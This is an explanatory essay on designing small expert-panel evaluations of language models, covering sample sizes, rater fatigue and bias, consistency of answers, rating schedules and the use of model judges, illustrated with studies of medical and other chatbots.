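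*CDTD-Agent* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme example of a study with many raters and few cases. It tests a system of the same name that looks up textbooks, guidelines and past cases before recommending treatment for diabetes. Thirty senior clinicians rated recommendations from the system, three general chatbots and two doctors on eight criteria, without knowing who or what had written each one. All 1,440 ratings were about one patient with complicated type 2 diabetes.

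For conventional medical treatment, CDTD-Agent averaged 4.07 out of 5 and GPT-4o averaged 1.50. The 95% confidence interval for the gap was 2.22 to 2.92 points, and the ICC for the panel's average was 0.99. Another 30 clinicians would probably rate those two documents much the same. But the interval reflects only the uncertainty about the raters. It doesn't show how the two systems would compare for a patient who was pregnant or had kidney failure, or whether GPT-4o would have done better on a second attempt.

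Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using 30 experts increased the number of ratings, not the number of cases or answers. The choice of patient may also have favoured their system, because the test case came from the same library as the 183 past cases that CDTD-Agent could consult, although it was not one of them. If each of the 30 clinicians had rated the recommendations for a different patient, the study would have provided much better evidence about the system with the same number of ratings.

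### When more questions don't help

A panel can also have too few raters. If one expert prefers Claude's style and another prefers ChatGPT's, these preferences affect every answer they read. For tests judged by language models, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives the smallest difference between two models that a test can reliably detect as about 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), and the same algebra applies to human raters. Adding questions does not reduce the part of the error that comes from judges' preferences for particular models.

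Suppose that experts' leanings towards or against each model have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With three experts, this contributes 0.2² ÷ 3, or 0.013, to the error variance. The two models would have to differ by about 0.32 points for the panel to distinguish them, even if the experts read a million answers. With 12 experts, the figure would fall to 0.16.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how best to divide a fixed number of ratings among items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could give more reproducible results than more items with fewer ratings.

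Both findings are plausible, because the best balance between raters and questions depends on where the variation comes from. If people differ greatly about each item, as they may over whether a remark is offensive, it is better to add raters. If raters mostly agree but the model does well on some questions and badly on others, as is usually the case with factual correctness, it is better to add questions. Three experts checking correctness could therefore each read 40 answers alone and another 20 that all three read. This would cover 140 answers in 180 readings and still allow the team to measure agreement.

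### How many comparisons does it take to separate two models?

Researchers often want to know whether one model is better than another. Suppose an expert sees an answer from each and picks the better one. If the models are equally good, each should win half the time. Let *d* be the distance between the true preference rate and one half, so *d* is 0.10 if experts prefer the better model 60% of the time.

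The number of comparisons needed follows from the amount of luck in the result. With *n* comparisons and models that are fairly close, the observed preference rate typically differs from the true one by about 0.5 ÷ √*n*. For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the observed rate must be at least 1.96 times that amount away from one half. A true rate exactly on that line would produce a significant result only about half the time. To succeed 90% of the time, the true rate has to be a further 1.282 times the typical error beyond the line:

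*d* = (1.96 + 1.282) × 0.5 ÷ √*n*

Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 2.63 ÷ *d*²

| Experts prefer the better model | *d* | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 0.20 | 66 |
| 60% of the time | 0.10 | 263 |
| 56% of the time | 0.06 | 731 |

Detecting a difference half as large between two models takes about four times as many comparisons. With only 40 comparisons, one model would have to win at least 27 for the result to be statistically significant. If experts truly preferred that model 60% of the time, it would win that many in only about one test in five. For a test of this size to have a 90% chance of identifying the better model, experts would have to prefer it at least about 76% of the time.

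Lee's estimates are deliberately optimistic, because they leave out ties and treat the judgements as independent. Even a slight shared influence on the judgements can make small differences impossible to detect. If every pair of judgements has a correlation of 0.01, the formula for related ratings implies that no number of them can give more information than 100 independent judgements. Lee found almost no such correlation between judgements on the same prompt in data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where many people vote on anonymous answers. Correlation is more likely in a panel of three, where each member judges dozens of answers.

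The Arena data also show that many differences between models are easy to detect. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, the median *d* was 0.32, which takes only 26 comparisons to detect. But six pairs had a *d* of 0.10 or less, and detecting the difference in a typical one of these would take about 500 comparisons. Small panels can therefore tell a good model from a poor one, but not distinguish two leading models of similar quality.

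Choosing the questions carefully can make a small set of ratings more informative. Lee found that the variance in preferences between prompts was about 1.5 times higher in the Arena, where users write their own prompts, than on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions. A panel could likewise choose questions that are likely to expose differences, but its results would then be a weaker guide to how a model handles the questions people usually ask.

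### An effect smaller than the experts' disagreement

A study can have both few rated answers and unreliable ratings. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a package of instructions and analysis tools improved AI-generated medical research. The task was to predict, from public data on gene activity, which patients with a common type of lung cancer would respond to immunotherapy. Six models produced 21 pieces of work, 12 with the package and nine without. Two experts rated each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing how it had been produced.

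Work done with the package scored 0.39 points higher on average than work done without it (5.50 versus 5.11). But the two experts' scores for the same piece of work differed by 0.67 points on average, and the single-rater ICC was −0.15, so they showed no sign of agreeing on which work was better. The 95% confidence interval for the effect was −0.04 to 0.90, which includes both a tiny loss and a substantial gain.

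Random disagreements average out over enough pieces of work, so a study can detect an effect of 0.39 points even when experts disagree by 0.67 points. This study's 21 pieces were too few. If the true effect is as large as the observed one, 0.73 standard deviations, then by a standard calculation a study would need about 80 pieces, 40 in each group, for a 90% chance of detecting it. All 21 pieces also came from one research task, so the study would have been weak evidence about other tasks even if the experts had agreed perfectly.

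The results for individual models are weaker still. GPT-5.4 appeared to gain 1.25 points from the package and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to lose 0.25, but the first figure comes from four pieces of work and the second from three. Yao and colleagues call these results descriptive but suggest that the package may have compensated for GPT-5.4's weaker starting point. There isn't enough evidence to show that GPT-5.4 benefited more than Claude, let alone why. The whole team works for AIPOCH, the company whose package it was testing, which is another reason to want a larger independent study.

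### Finding no difference is not finding equality

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that the models are equally good, or only that the test was too small to detect a difference. The diabetes study found no significant difference between CDTD-Agent and either doctor on conventional treatment, but Zhang and colleagues rightly warn that this doesn't make the system equivalent to a doctor. Even for the one patient in the study, the interval for the gap between CDTD-Agent and the second doctor ran from 0.22 points in the doctor's favour to 0.48 in the system's.

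To show that two models are practically equal, researchers must first decide how large a difference would matter. They can then use *two one-sided tests*, one to rule out that the first model is that much better and one to rule out that it is that much worse. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) used this method. In the study, 47 people rated ten models on 62 questions by comparing the models' answers with experts' reference answers. Eight of the models had similar scores. All 28 pairs among these eight passed as equivalent with a margin of five percentage points, but only 24 did with a margin of three.

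Showing that two models are equal takes at least as much data as finding a difference between them. By the same kind of calculation as before, it would take about 270 independent comparisons to show that experts prefer one model between 40% and 60% of the time, even if the models were equal. A panel with 40 comparisons can only report the confidence interval and the differences it has not ruled out.

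### One answer per question

Asking each question once gives a reasonable estimate of a model's average score, but it can't show whether the model is consistent. For example, two models could both score about 36 out of 40. Model A always gets the same 90% of questions right and the rest wrong, while Model B has a 90% chance of getting any question right each time. If researchers ask every question three times, Model A will get 90% of them right all three times, but Model B will do so for only about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

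A user who asks Model B the same question twice will often notice a contradiction and can investigate. Asking Model A again won't reveal its mistake, because the model will repeat it.

A model's answers to the same question can vary a good deal. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* describes a test in which researchers asked four models, four times each, to recommend treatment for 107 people with cancers of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts. On average, Gemini 3 Pro's later recommendations differed from its first in 12.8% of cases, while GPT-4o's differed in 30.2%. Yet GPT-4o, the less consistent model, matched the decision of the hospital's specialists slightly more often, in 73% of cases against 67% for Gemini. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, three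 runs gave fully consistent results for only 61 of 90 combinations of a patient and a guideline.

An average score can hide how much a model's scores vary on the same case. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* reports three rounds of scores on 54 medical cases. GPT-5.1 averaged 12.9 out of 15, in the middle of the group, but its scores for the same case varied about twice as much as those of the next most variable model. On one case, its best and worst scores were 11 points apart. Similar averages in every round don't show that a model is reliable either, because higher scores on some cases can cancel out lower scores on others.

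A newer model can be less consistent than an older one. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested whether different versions could tell people how urgently they needed medical care, putting each of 45 cases to each version ten times. o4-mini-high was right on some attempts and wrong on others in 44% of cases, compared with 11% for the much older GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 was more consistent mainly because it was wrong on all ten attempts in 49% of cases, compared with 9% for o4-mini-high.

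For *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn and colleagues collected five answers to every question from each model, 40,500 in all, and had a language model score them with the experts' rubrics. The average score was 82%, but 14% of the answers scored below 65%, a poor score given that even an empty answer can earn about half marks. The team describes this share as roughly one in ten, though it is closer to one in seven. GPT 5.0 had the fewest low scores, at 156 out of 2,250, while Qwen 3 had 800.

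Some low scores came from hard questions and others from bad luck. On 7% of the questions, all 18 models averaged below 65%, so asking again or switching to another model would not have helped much. The five answers to a single question also differed, with an average standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. This would add only about 1.3 points of uncertainty to an average over 40 questions, because the variations largely cancel out, but someone who asks a single question and gets one answer is exposed to the full variation.

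*A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* points out that small changes in wording can also produce a different answer, even when the meaning is the same. One patient might ask about "water tablets" and another about "diuretics". A panel that tests only specialists' wording won't find out whether the model gives both patients the same advice.

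A panel's verdict on one version of a model is not a safe guide to the next. In *HelpBench*, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 16 points higher than Qwen 3, but Grok 4.20 scored three points lower than Grok 4. Users also can't always see when a company has changed the model behind a chatbot.

A panel can check a model's consistency without rating several answers to every question. With a budget of 80 answers, for example, it could ask 40 questions once, then ask ten of them four more times, twice in the original words and twice in a patient's words. The 40 extra answers would show whether the model's advice on those ten topics was stable, though the test would still cover only 40 questions. With so few repeated topics, the panel would detect only serious inconsistency.

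### What small panels do well

Small panels are good at finding common failures but poor at proving safety, and the same arithmetic explains both. The table shows the chance of at least one dangerous answer in samples of different sizes.

| True rate of dangerous answers | 20 answers | 40 answers | 300 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 64% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 33% | 95% |
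| 0.1% | 2% | 4% | 26% |

If one answer in ten is dangerous, 40 answers will almost certainly include at least one, and a developer can start work on the problem without knowing the exact rate. A single example can justify that work if it is bad enough. One model in the *HelpBench* study produced an answer recommending that a person hiding from an abuser wear a disguise to a shop, because "abusers rarely go to stores midday". This advice could get someone hurt, and a developer can see that without a confidence interval.

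Experts can also explain what is wrong with an answer, which a larger set of scores may not reveal. After the main diabetes study, two clinicians reread the three general chatbots' advice on conventional treatment under eight headings. They found that GPT-4o had covered none of them adequately. Its notable omissions included the patient's thyroid problem, screening for complications and drug safety checks. A developer can act on these findings much more easily than on an average score of 1.50.

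In the review, the two clinicians judged that the chatbot Doubao had covered five of the eight headings adequately, more than either of its rivals, yet the 30 raters had given it the lowest average score for treatment. The raters may have objected to one serious fault, or they may have judged the answer differently from the clinicians. The study did not collect their reasons, so there is no way to tell. Asking for a short written comment with each low score would have been more useful than adding ten raters.

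A small panel can also help plan a larger test by showing which topics cause trouble, which criteria confuse raters and roughly how much answers vary. Lee suggests estimating *d* from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, which implies that the full study needs 731. That figure is only a rough guide, because the Wilson interval for 28 wins out of 50 is 42% to 69%. The full study might need as few as 75 comparisons, or there might be no difference to find.

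If the panel finds several errors about drug doses, the researchers might write 300 more questions about doses. They should report those results separately from the model's general score. Otherwise the model will look worse than it is, because they chose a subject on which it does badly.

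## What happens to ratings when each expert must read hundreds of answers?

Asking more questions usually gives a panel more information about a model, but it also gives the experts more answers to read. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, six systems each answered 50 questions about mouth cancer three times, producing 900 answers. Three surgeons rated every answer, for a total of 2,700 ratings. For each answer, they gave scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, comprehensiveness and clarity, and decided whether it contained false or invented content and whether it cited the clinical guideline. Each surgeon therefore made 4,500 judgements. If the answers averaged 400 words, reading them once at 240 words a minute would take each surgeon 25 hours, not counting time spent comparing them with the guideline.

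In a study by Aledhari and colleagues, 47 volunteers each compared 620 answers with experts' reference answers. This took each volunteer about 60 hours, or nearly six minutes per answer. The team had planned for two to four weeks, but the median participant took 30 days and the slowest took 60 days. At the same pace, 900 answers would take 87 hours, more than two working weeks.

Extra criteria add to each expert's workload. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, studied whether chatbots encourage people who seek emotional support to rely on them too much. Their clinical reviewers made 20 judgements about each answer and highlighted the words that supported each one. A reviewer who rated 900 answers this way would make 18,000 judgements.

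### What can change between the first answer and the last

Suppose Anna, one of the experts in the earlier example, now has 900 answers to read. Her scores could change over the weeks in several ways, and each would leave a different pattern in the data.

| Problem | What Anna does | Trace in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Reads less carefully | She agrees less with her colleagues and with her own earlier scores |
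| Drift | Gradually changes her standard, so that an answer worth 4 in the first week gets 3 in the fourth | Later scores shift in one direction |
| Repetition | Gives the same score again without much thought | Long runs of identical scores |
| Contrast | Marks down a decent answer because the one before it was excellent | Low scores tend to follow good answers |
| Less checking | Stops looking up doses | She misses more planted errors, though her scores may otherwise look normal |

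Repetition pulls a score towards the previous one, while contrast pushes it away. These effects can cancel out, so measuring only the average effect of the previous answer might reveal neither. Agreement between experts is also a poor way to detect drift, because it stays high if they all drift in the same direction. It may even rise when they stop checking facts, because they are then all judging by how plausible the answers sound.

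### Evidence from short texts

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest record of ratings getting worse. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The overall figure of 0.76 is "excellent" by the usual convention, so a reader who saw only that number would miss the decline.

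Runs of identical labels also became longer, from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the three students. The team considers this consistent with labelling without paying attention, but attentive people produce runs too. If labels came in random order, in the proportions of the finished dataset, the average run would be about 1.6. A batch with more neutral tweets would also have longer runs, so the increase is only weak evidence of inattention.

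The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, but speed didn't predict agreement. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high. A research team that looked only for suspiciously fast ratings would have missed the decline in agreement.

The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest giving annotators a fixed period for each batch. This is sensible, but the time gap may not itself have caused the disagreement. The later batches were spread over more days and also fell around deadlines and the end of the semester, when the students were distracted. And three people who label the same tweet within a minute are probably working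 side by side, so they could have discussed it even though they couldn't see one another's labels.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, looked for drift more directly and found little. Two experienced researchers in natural language processing (NLP) read 1,000 short passages from papers in their field that contained the phrase "rather than", and labelled each use as legitimate, annoying or unsure. In each of two batches, 40 passages from early in the sequence reappeared later under new identifiers. The first researcher gave the same label to 61 of these 80 hidden repeats and the second to 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it.

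This test could easily have missed a real shift. Few of the 80 repeats can have been annoying the first time, which left little room for a change. Each repeat also came back within the same batch, so the test could not detect a change between batches. The second researcher found 5.6% of uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day, though chance could explain the difference. The first researcher's rate was stable across the two batches, at about 11.5%, but reached 17.9% in a later set, and this researcher reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase.

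Neither study shows much about how a doctor would rate the 800th long answer. A tweet takes seconds to judge and contains no dose to look up, and whether a phrase is annoying is a matter of taste. The students' decline also began early compared with the hours an expert panel may work. At their median pace, all 3,565 tweets would have taken between nine and 20 hours, while Aledhari's volunteers needed 60. But specialists have more training and may care more about the result. Busy weeks are probably also a problem for doctors who rate answers around their clinics.

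### The surgeons' second round

The mouth cancer study offers better evidence about experts and long answers, although it was not designed to measure fatigue. One of the six systems was a custom version of ChatGPT that could look up passages in the German clinical guideline before answering, a technique called *retrieval*. The surgeons gave its answers an average of 3.80 for accuracy in the first round and 4.78 in a later round, when they scored the same answers with the citations removed.

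That rise of 0.98 points is about as large as the custom system's lead in the first round, when it beat the average of the other five by 0.97. Yet the intraclass correlation for the surgeons' averaged accuracy scores was 0.96 in the first round and 0.965 in the second, so they seem to have shifted their standard a long way together.

The custom system's score rose in the second round even though the competition was stronger. Eight of the 13 sets of answers in that round came from systems with access to the guideline or other medical literature, compared with two of the six in the first. If the surgeons had been judging each answer against its neighbours, the score should have fallen, so contrast can't explain the rise. The research team attributes the rise to the surgeons' expectations, because they could tell which answers had used the guideline. But 89% of the custom system's answers had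 cited the guideline in the first round, so the surgeons could probably recognise them then too. Their expectations may have grown stronger between the rounds, or they may have become more lenient.

The surgeons also flagged more answers for false content in the second round (16.5%) than in the first (about 6.5% on average), even though more of the systems could look things up. In the first round, they flagged only 1.3% of the answers from Mistral Small 3.2. This is hard to reconcile with the model's average accuracy score of 2.63, which means that more than one in six of its scores must have been 1 or 2, defined on the scale as completely or mostly incorrect. Perhaps the surgeons checked less carefully when they had 900 answers to read, or perhaps they first took the flag to mean only outright inventions. Many of the second-round answers were also new, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

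None of this isolates the effect of tiredness. That would require comparing answers that experts happened to read early with similar answers they happened to read late. Aledhari and colleagues may already have the data, since they randomised the order of 29,140 ratings. Their main statistical model has terms for the chatbot, the question and the participant, but not for a rating's position in the sequence. Adding that term would show whether scores rose or fell as people worked through the answers.

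### When a good style passes for a correct answer

Raters can see at once whether an answer is long, fluent and confident, but they need more time to check whether it is true. Hurried ratings may therefore depend more on style.

Wu and Aji (2023) tested this in *Style Over Substance* using answers with deliberate faults. They had GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number and seriousness of factual errors, and the quality of the English. Twenty experts in English, all with master's degrees or higher, then compared pairs of answers. They were not experts in the subjects of the questions, which were meant to need no special knowledge.

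Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The experts' ratings for some of the answers were:

| Type of answer | About 100 words | About 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 892 | 832 |

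A longer answer with one minor error would beat a short correct one about 65% of the time, and a longer answer with several minor errors would roughly tie with it. The experts marked down major errors, unlike crowd workers recruited online, who rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones.

These figures are rough, because the experts made only 200 comparisons and each type of answer appeared in about 33 of them. Preferring the longer answer was sometimes reasonable, since it may have contained more useful advice. But a minor error hurt an answer only slightly, which suggests that many experts didn't notice it. They took about two minutes per comparison, and reading two 100-word answers takes most of a minute, which leaves little time to look anything up.

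The experts also tended to prefer whichever answer came second, while the crowd workers tended to prefer the first. Showing every pair in both orders cancels this effect in the totals but doubles the number of comparisons.

An answer's confident tone can also distort ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. They found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people perceived, and that overall preference scores gave too little weight to whether an answer was true. Scoring correctness separately reduces the underweighting, but tone can still affect the correctness score.

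Another risk is the *halo effect*, in which one good quality raises the scores for all the others. The surgeons seem to have partly resisted it. For example, they gave GPT-OSS-120B 4.76 for clarity but only 2.54 for accuracy. Wu and Aji suggest asking separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 a noticeably better judge of accuracy but didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' ratings. Rating accuracy separately doesn't help much if raters have no time to check the facts.

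Hurry probably strengthens all these effects, but Wu and Aji didn't vary how much time people had. A panel could test this by giving experts the same flawed answers early and late in the work, or with and without a time limit.

### Raters who know whose answer they are reading

After the first round of the mouth cancer study, the researchers worried that citations had revealed which answers were based on the guideline. They used software to delete every reference to a source, checked that this had not removed any clinical content, and shuffled the answers. They then asked the surgeons to guess whether each answer had used the guideline. The surgeons were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

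Length may have helped the surgeons guess which answers had used the guideline, since those averaged 264 words and the others 484. Quality probably helped too, because the surgeons had the guideline's answer in front of them and could see which replies matched it closely. This makes their correct guesses hard to interpret. Experts can recognise a much better system by the quality of its answers, so removing every clue would also hide the improvement. But surgeons who knew which answers had used the guideline could also favour them, and the scores can't separate that bias from a real difference in quality. The researchers therefore relied mainly on measures that needed no human raters, such as whether the cited passages were among those the system had retrieved.

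The volunteers in the study by Aledhari and colleagues had a more direct way of knowing which chatbot had written an answer. Each of them put the 62 questions to the ten chatbots, copied the answers and later rated them with the names removed. Anyone who remembered an answer, or had noticed how each chatbot tends to write, would have known its source. On average, participants rated Claude's answers 33.5 percentage points closer to the reference answers than ChatGPT's, but the gap was only 1.2 points when software measured textual similarity. The team concludes that people perceive differences in quality that such software cannot detect. That may be true, but raters who favoured certain chatbots could have produced the same pattern. Having someone else collect the answers would have removed much of this doubt.

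Recognising a system's answers matters most when the rater wants a particular result. Researchers often rate answers from a system they built, or to test their own theory. Even if the names are hidden, they are the people most likely to recognise their system's style. The mouth cancer team sensibly chose surgeons who had played no part in writing the questions or setting up the systems, although those surgeons may still have expected the guideline to help.

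In the study of "rather than", both main raters were authors who expected the phrase to annoy them more in papers from 2026 than in papers from 2019. Zamaraeva and colleagues hid the year and source of each passage, but acknowledge that this expectation may have made the raters more alert to the phrase in general. Both raters found the newer uses annoying far more often. A third author, who labelled only 51 passages, found 12 of 16 uses from 2019 annoying and 17 of 26 from 2026, a difference that is not significant. The team reports these labels in an appendix but leaves them out of its main results. It may have had good reason to do so, because this author seems to have used the label very differently. Still, authors who rate their own material also decide whose ratings count, so it is safer to set the rule for excluding a rater before anyone starts rating.

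### What the usual precautions leave unsolved

The simplest precaution is to limit each session. Aledhari and colleagues asked participants to rate no more than 60 answers at a time and to take breaks. At nearly six minutes each, 60 answers would take almost six hours, but participants reported working one to four hours a day, so the limit can't have restricted many of them. A cap of 20 answers, or about two hours, would be more useful. But shorter sessions spread the work over more days, so raters' standards have more time to drift. A team worried about both problems should set a daily limit and a final deadline.

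Changing the order of the answers is another common precaution. In a *Latin square*, each model appears equally often at each stage. With three models and three raters, one rater would read A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. If tiredness lowers every score in the final third of the work by 0.3 points, each model loses 0.1 on average and the ranking stays the same. The scores are still too low, and careless reading still adds random error.

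Spreading each model's answers evenly across the work also doesn't protect the comparison if tired raters miss more mistakes. Suppose model A gives 10 wrong answers in 100 and model B gives 30. Experts who catch 80% of mistakes would find 8 and 24. If they catch only 40% in the second half of the work, they would find 6 and 18. Both models look safer than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 16 to 12, even though raters were tired for the same share of each model's answers.

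Full shuffling also makes answers harder to check. An expert who reads six answers to the same question in a row has to look up the guideline only once, but one who reads them weeks apart may have to look it up six times, or may not look it up at all. Grouping answers by question makes checking easier but contrast effects more likely. A reasonable compromise is to group the answers and vary both the order of the questions and the order of the models within each group.

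Hidden repeats measure some of the problems that shuffling only spreads across the answers. If an expert's two scores for the same answer typically differ by 0.7 points, 30 repeats are enough to estimate the average shift to within about a quarter of a point. The repeated answers should come from the first days and appear again in the last, to reveal any change between sessions. However, an expert may remember a long answer, and one who recalls the earlier score will look more consistent than they are. Repeats also can't reveal a mistake that the expert makes both times.

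Practice answers help raters start from the same standard. The surgeons discussed ten pilot answers together. Aledhari's volunteers had five practice questions and needed 80% agreement with expert ratings to continue, and all 47 passed. Five questions are a weak test, because someone who matches the experts only 60% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of matching them on at least four of the five. Badawi and colleagues used a more thorough process, in which seven reviewers rated a practice set, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then rated again. The team compared both rounds with the judgements of three senior experts. Agreement with those experts was 78.8%, though for six of the 20 criteria a neighbouring score counted as a match.

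All this happens before rating begins, so it can't show what standard the experts are using a month later. Keeping some of the practice answers back and slipping a few into each session would help. Answers with planted errors, like the defective templates the engineers had to find in an earlier example, would be especially useful. If experts caught a smaller share of these errors as the work went on, that would be direct evidence that they were checking less.

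### A schedule for 900 answers

Reducing the experts' workload addresses the cause of the problem. Some criteria can be dropped with little loss of information. The surgeons' average scores for clarity ranged only from 4.76 to 4.92 across the six systems, so each surgeon's 900 clarity ratings did little to distinguish the systems. A computer search for guideline names and chapter numbers could have done much of the work of recording citations. Dropping both criteria would have cut each surgeon's decisions from 4,500 to 2,700, but each would still have had to read 900 answers.

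Software can also help people choose what to read. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds words and phrases systematically more common in one set of answers than in another, so that a person can read the relevant passages. It helps people notice differences in tone or stereotypes, but it is unlikely to find a wrong dose that occurs in a single answer.

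Dividing the answers among the experts, with some overlap, saves more reading. The 900 answers are three attempts by each of six systems at 50 questions. Each of the three experts can read one attempt per system at every question, which makes 300 answers. Each expert then covers every question and reads the same number of answers from every system, so one expert's *severity* affects all the systems alike.

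The experts also need to read some of the same answers, or nobody can measure their agreement. The researchers could pick 24 questions and one system for each, with each system chosen four times. All three experts would read all three attempts in these 24 cases, or 72 answers. Each expert already has 24 of them and so reads 48 more. Because everyone reads complete sets of attempts, the researchers can tell how much of the variation comes from the systems and how much from the experts. Adding 30 hidden repeats per expert gives this schedule:

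| Part of the schedule | Answers per expert | Readings in total |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt for each question and system | 300 | 900 |
| Shared answers first assigned to the other two experts | 48 | 144 |
| Hidden repeats | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 378 | 1,134 |

This is 42% of the original 2,700 readings. At the pace of Aledhari's volunteers, each expert would need about 37 hours instead of 87, or 19 sessions instead of 45 at 20 answers per session.

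The drawback is that only one expert reads each of the other 828 answers. Suppose that 30 of the 900 answers are dangerous and that an expert misses one dangerous answer in five. If all three experts read everything and their lapses are independent, they have about a 79% chance of finding all 30 and will rarely miss more than one. Under the divided schedule, they will miss five or six on average. The difference is smaller if the heavier load makes experts careless. If reading all 900 answers causes each expert to miss half of the dangerous ones, the three together will overlook about four.

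A second reading for safety alone would catch most of the dangerous answers missed in the first. Each expert would check 276 answers that a colleague had scored, without seeing the scores, and decide only whether following the advice could hurt someone. Each expert would then read 654 answers in total. If the second reading also missed one in five dangerous answers, the panel would overlook about one in the whole set.

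## Can a language model take over part of the rating?

Even a well-planned schedule leaves each expert with hundreds of answers to read, and some tests are too large for any small panel. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on the care of people with cancer of the upper throat. Their rubrics contain 17,688 criteria, so checking every model against every criterion takes about 530,000 decisions. The physicians who rated blood-count reports gave 9,000 scores each. At that workload, the checking would take nearly 60 physicians.

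Researchers therefore often give most of the scoring to a *model judge*, a language model that scores other models' answers. Usually, experts score a small sample, the researchers adjust the judge's instructions until its scores resemble the experts', and the judge then scores the rest.

### Tuning a judge to match the experts

Meiklejohn and colleagues used this arrangement to score their 40,500 answers about digital security. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rubrics and the 450 answers their experts had already scored, one per question, and asked it to mark each criterion as met or unmet, with a short explanation. When Gemini's marks differed from the experts' on a delivery criterion, such as whether an answer contained too much information, the researchers read Gemini's explanation and reworded the criterion's description. They stopped when further changes no longer brought the two sets of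 scores closer.

The final correlation between judge and experts was 0.96 for the factual criteria and 0.78 for delivery, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell exactly together. The difference makes sense because it is easy to check whether an answer mentions pluggable transports, but there is no clear point at which an answer becomes too long for a worried reader. Meiklejohn and colleagues think that both the judge and their experts may have applied the delivery criteria inconsistently.

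A high correlation doesn't show that the scores are right on average. A judge that scored every answer ten points too high, like a lenient expert, would still rank the models correctly, but an average of 82% should then be 72%.

The team also used the correlation to decide when to stop adjusting the instructions, so the judge may do slightly worse on new answers. It would have been safer to tune the judge on 300 of the experts' scores and keep the other 150 for a single final test. The answers the experts scored also came from only six models, whereas the judge later scored answers from 18, some of them newer. If a new model writes in a different style, a judge tuned on older answers may score its answers inaccurately, so it is worth having experts score a few from each new model.

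Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to compare pieces of professional work. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The 66% figure excludes 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader has no internet access, can run only one programming language and processes sounds other than speech poorly. The team offers the grader as a cheaper option but still recommends human experts.

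Older model judges did about as well on a different task. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), a model judge agreed with dietitians on which of two answers was better overall 68% of the time, and with clinical psychologists 64% of the time. Those judges are long out of date, but agreement rates for any judge are hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the experts are.

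### Why a judge can match the panel better than the experts match one another

Suppose three experts mark answers as safe or unsafe, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any given pair will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for both right plus 0.2 × 0.2 for both wrong). The majority vote of all three is right about 90% of the time, because the other two usually outvote one expert's mistake.

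A model judge that is also right 80% of the time would agree with the majority in about 74% of cases. A paper could then truthfully report that the judge agrees with the panel more often than the experts agree with one another, even though the judge is no more accurate than any of them. Even a judge that was right only 73% of the time would match the majority as often as the experts matched each other.

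The judge has an easier target because the vote has already removed much of the individual experts' noise. A fairer test compares the judge with one expert at a time, as Patwardhan's team did. Under the same assumptions, and ignoring ties, experts who agree with each other 71% of the time are each right about 82% of the time. A perfect grader would therefore agree with a single expert 82% of the time, rather than 71%. The real grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, which implies that it is right about 75% of the time. That is useful, but it is about seven points below an expert's accuracy, and neither is close to perfect.

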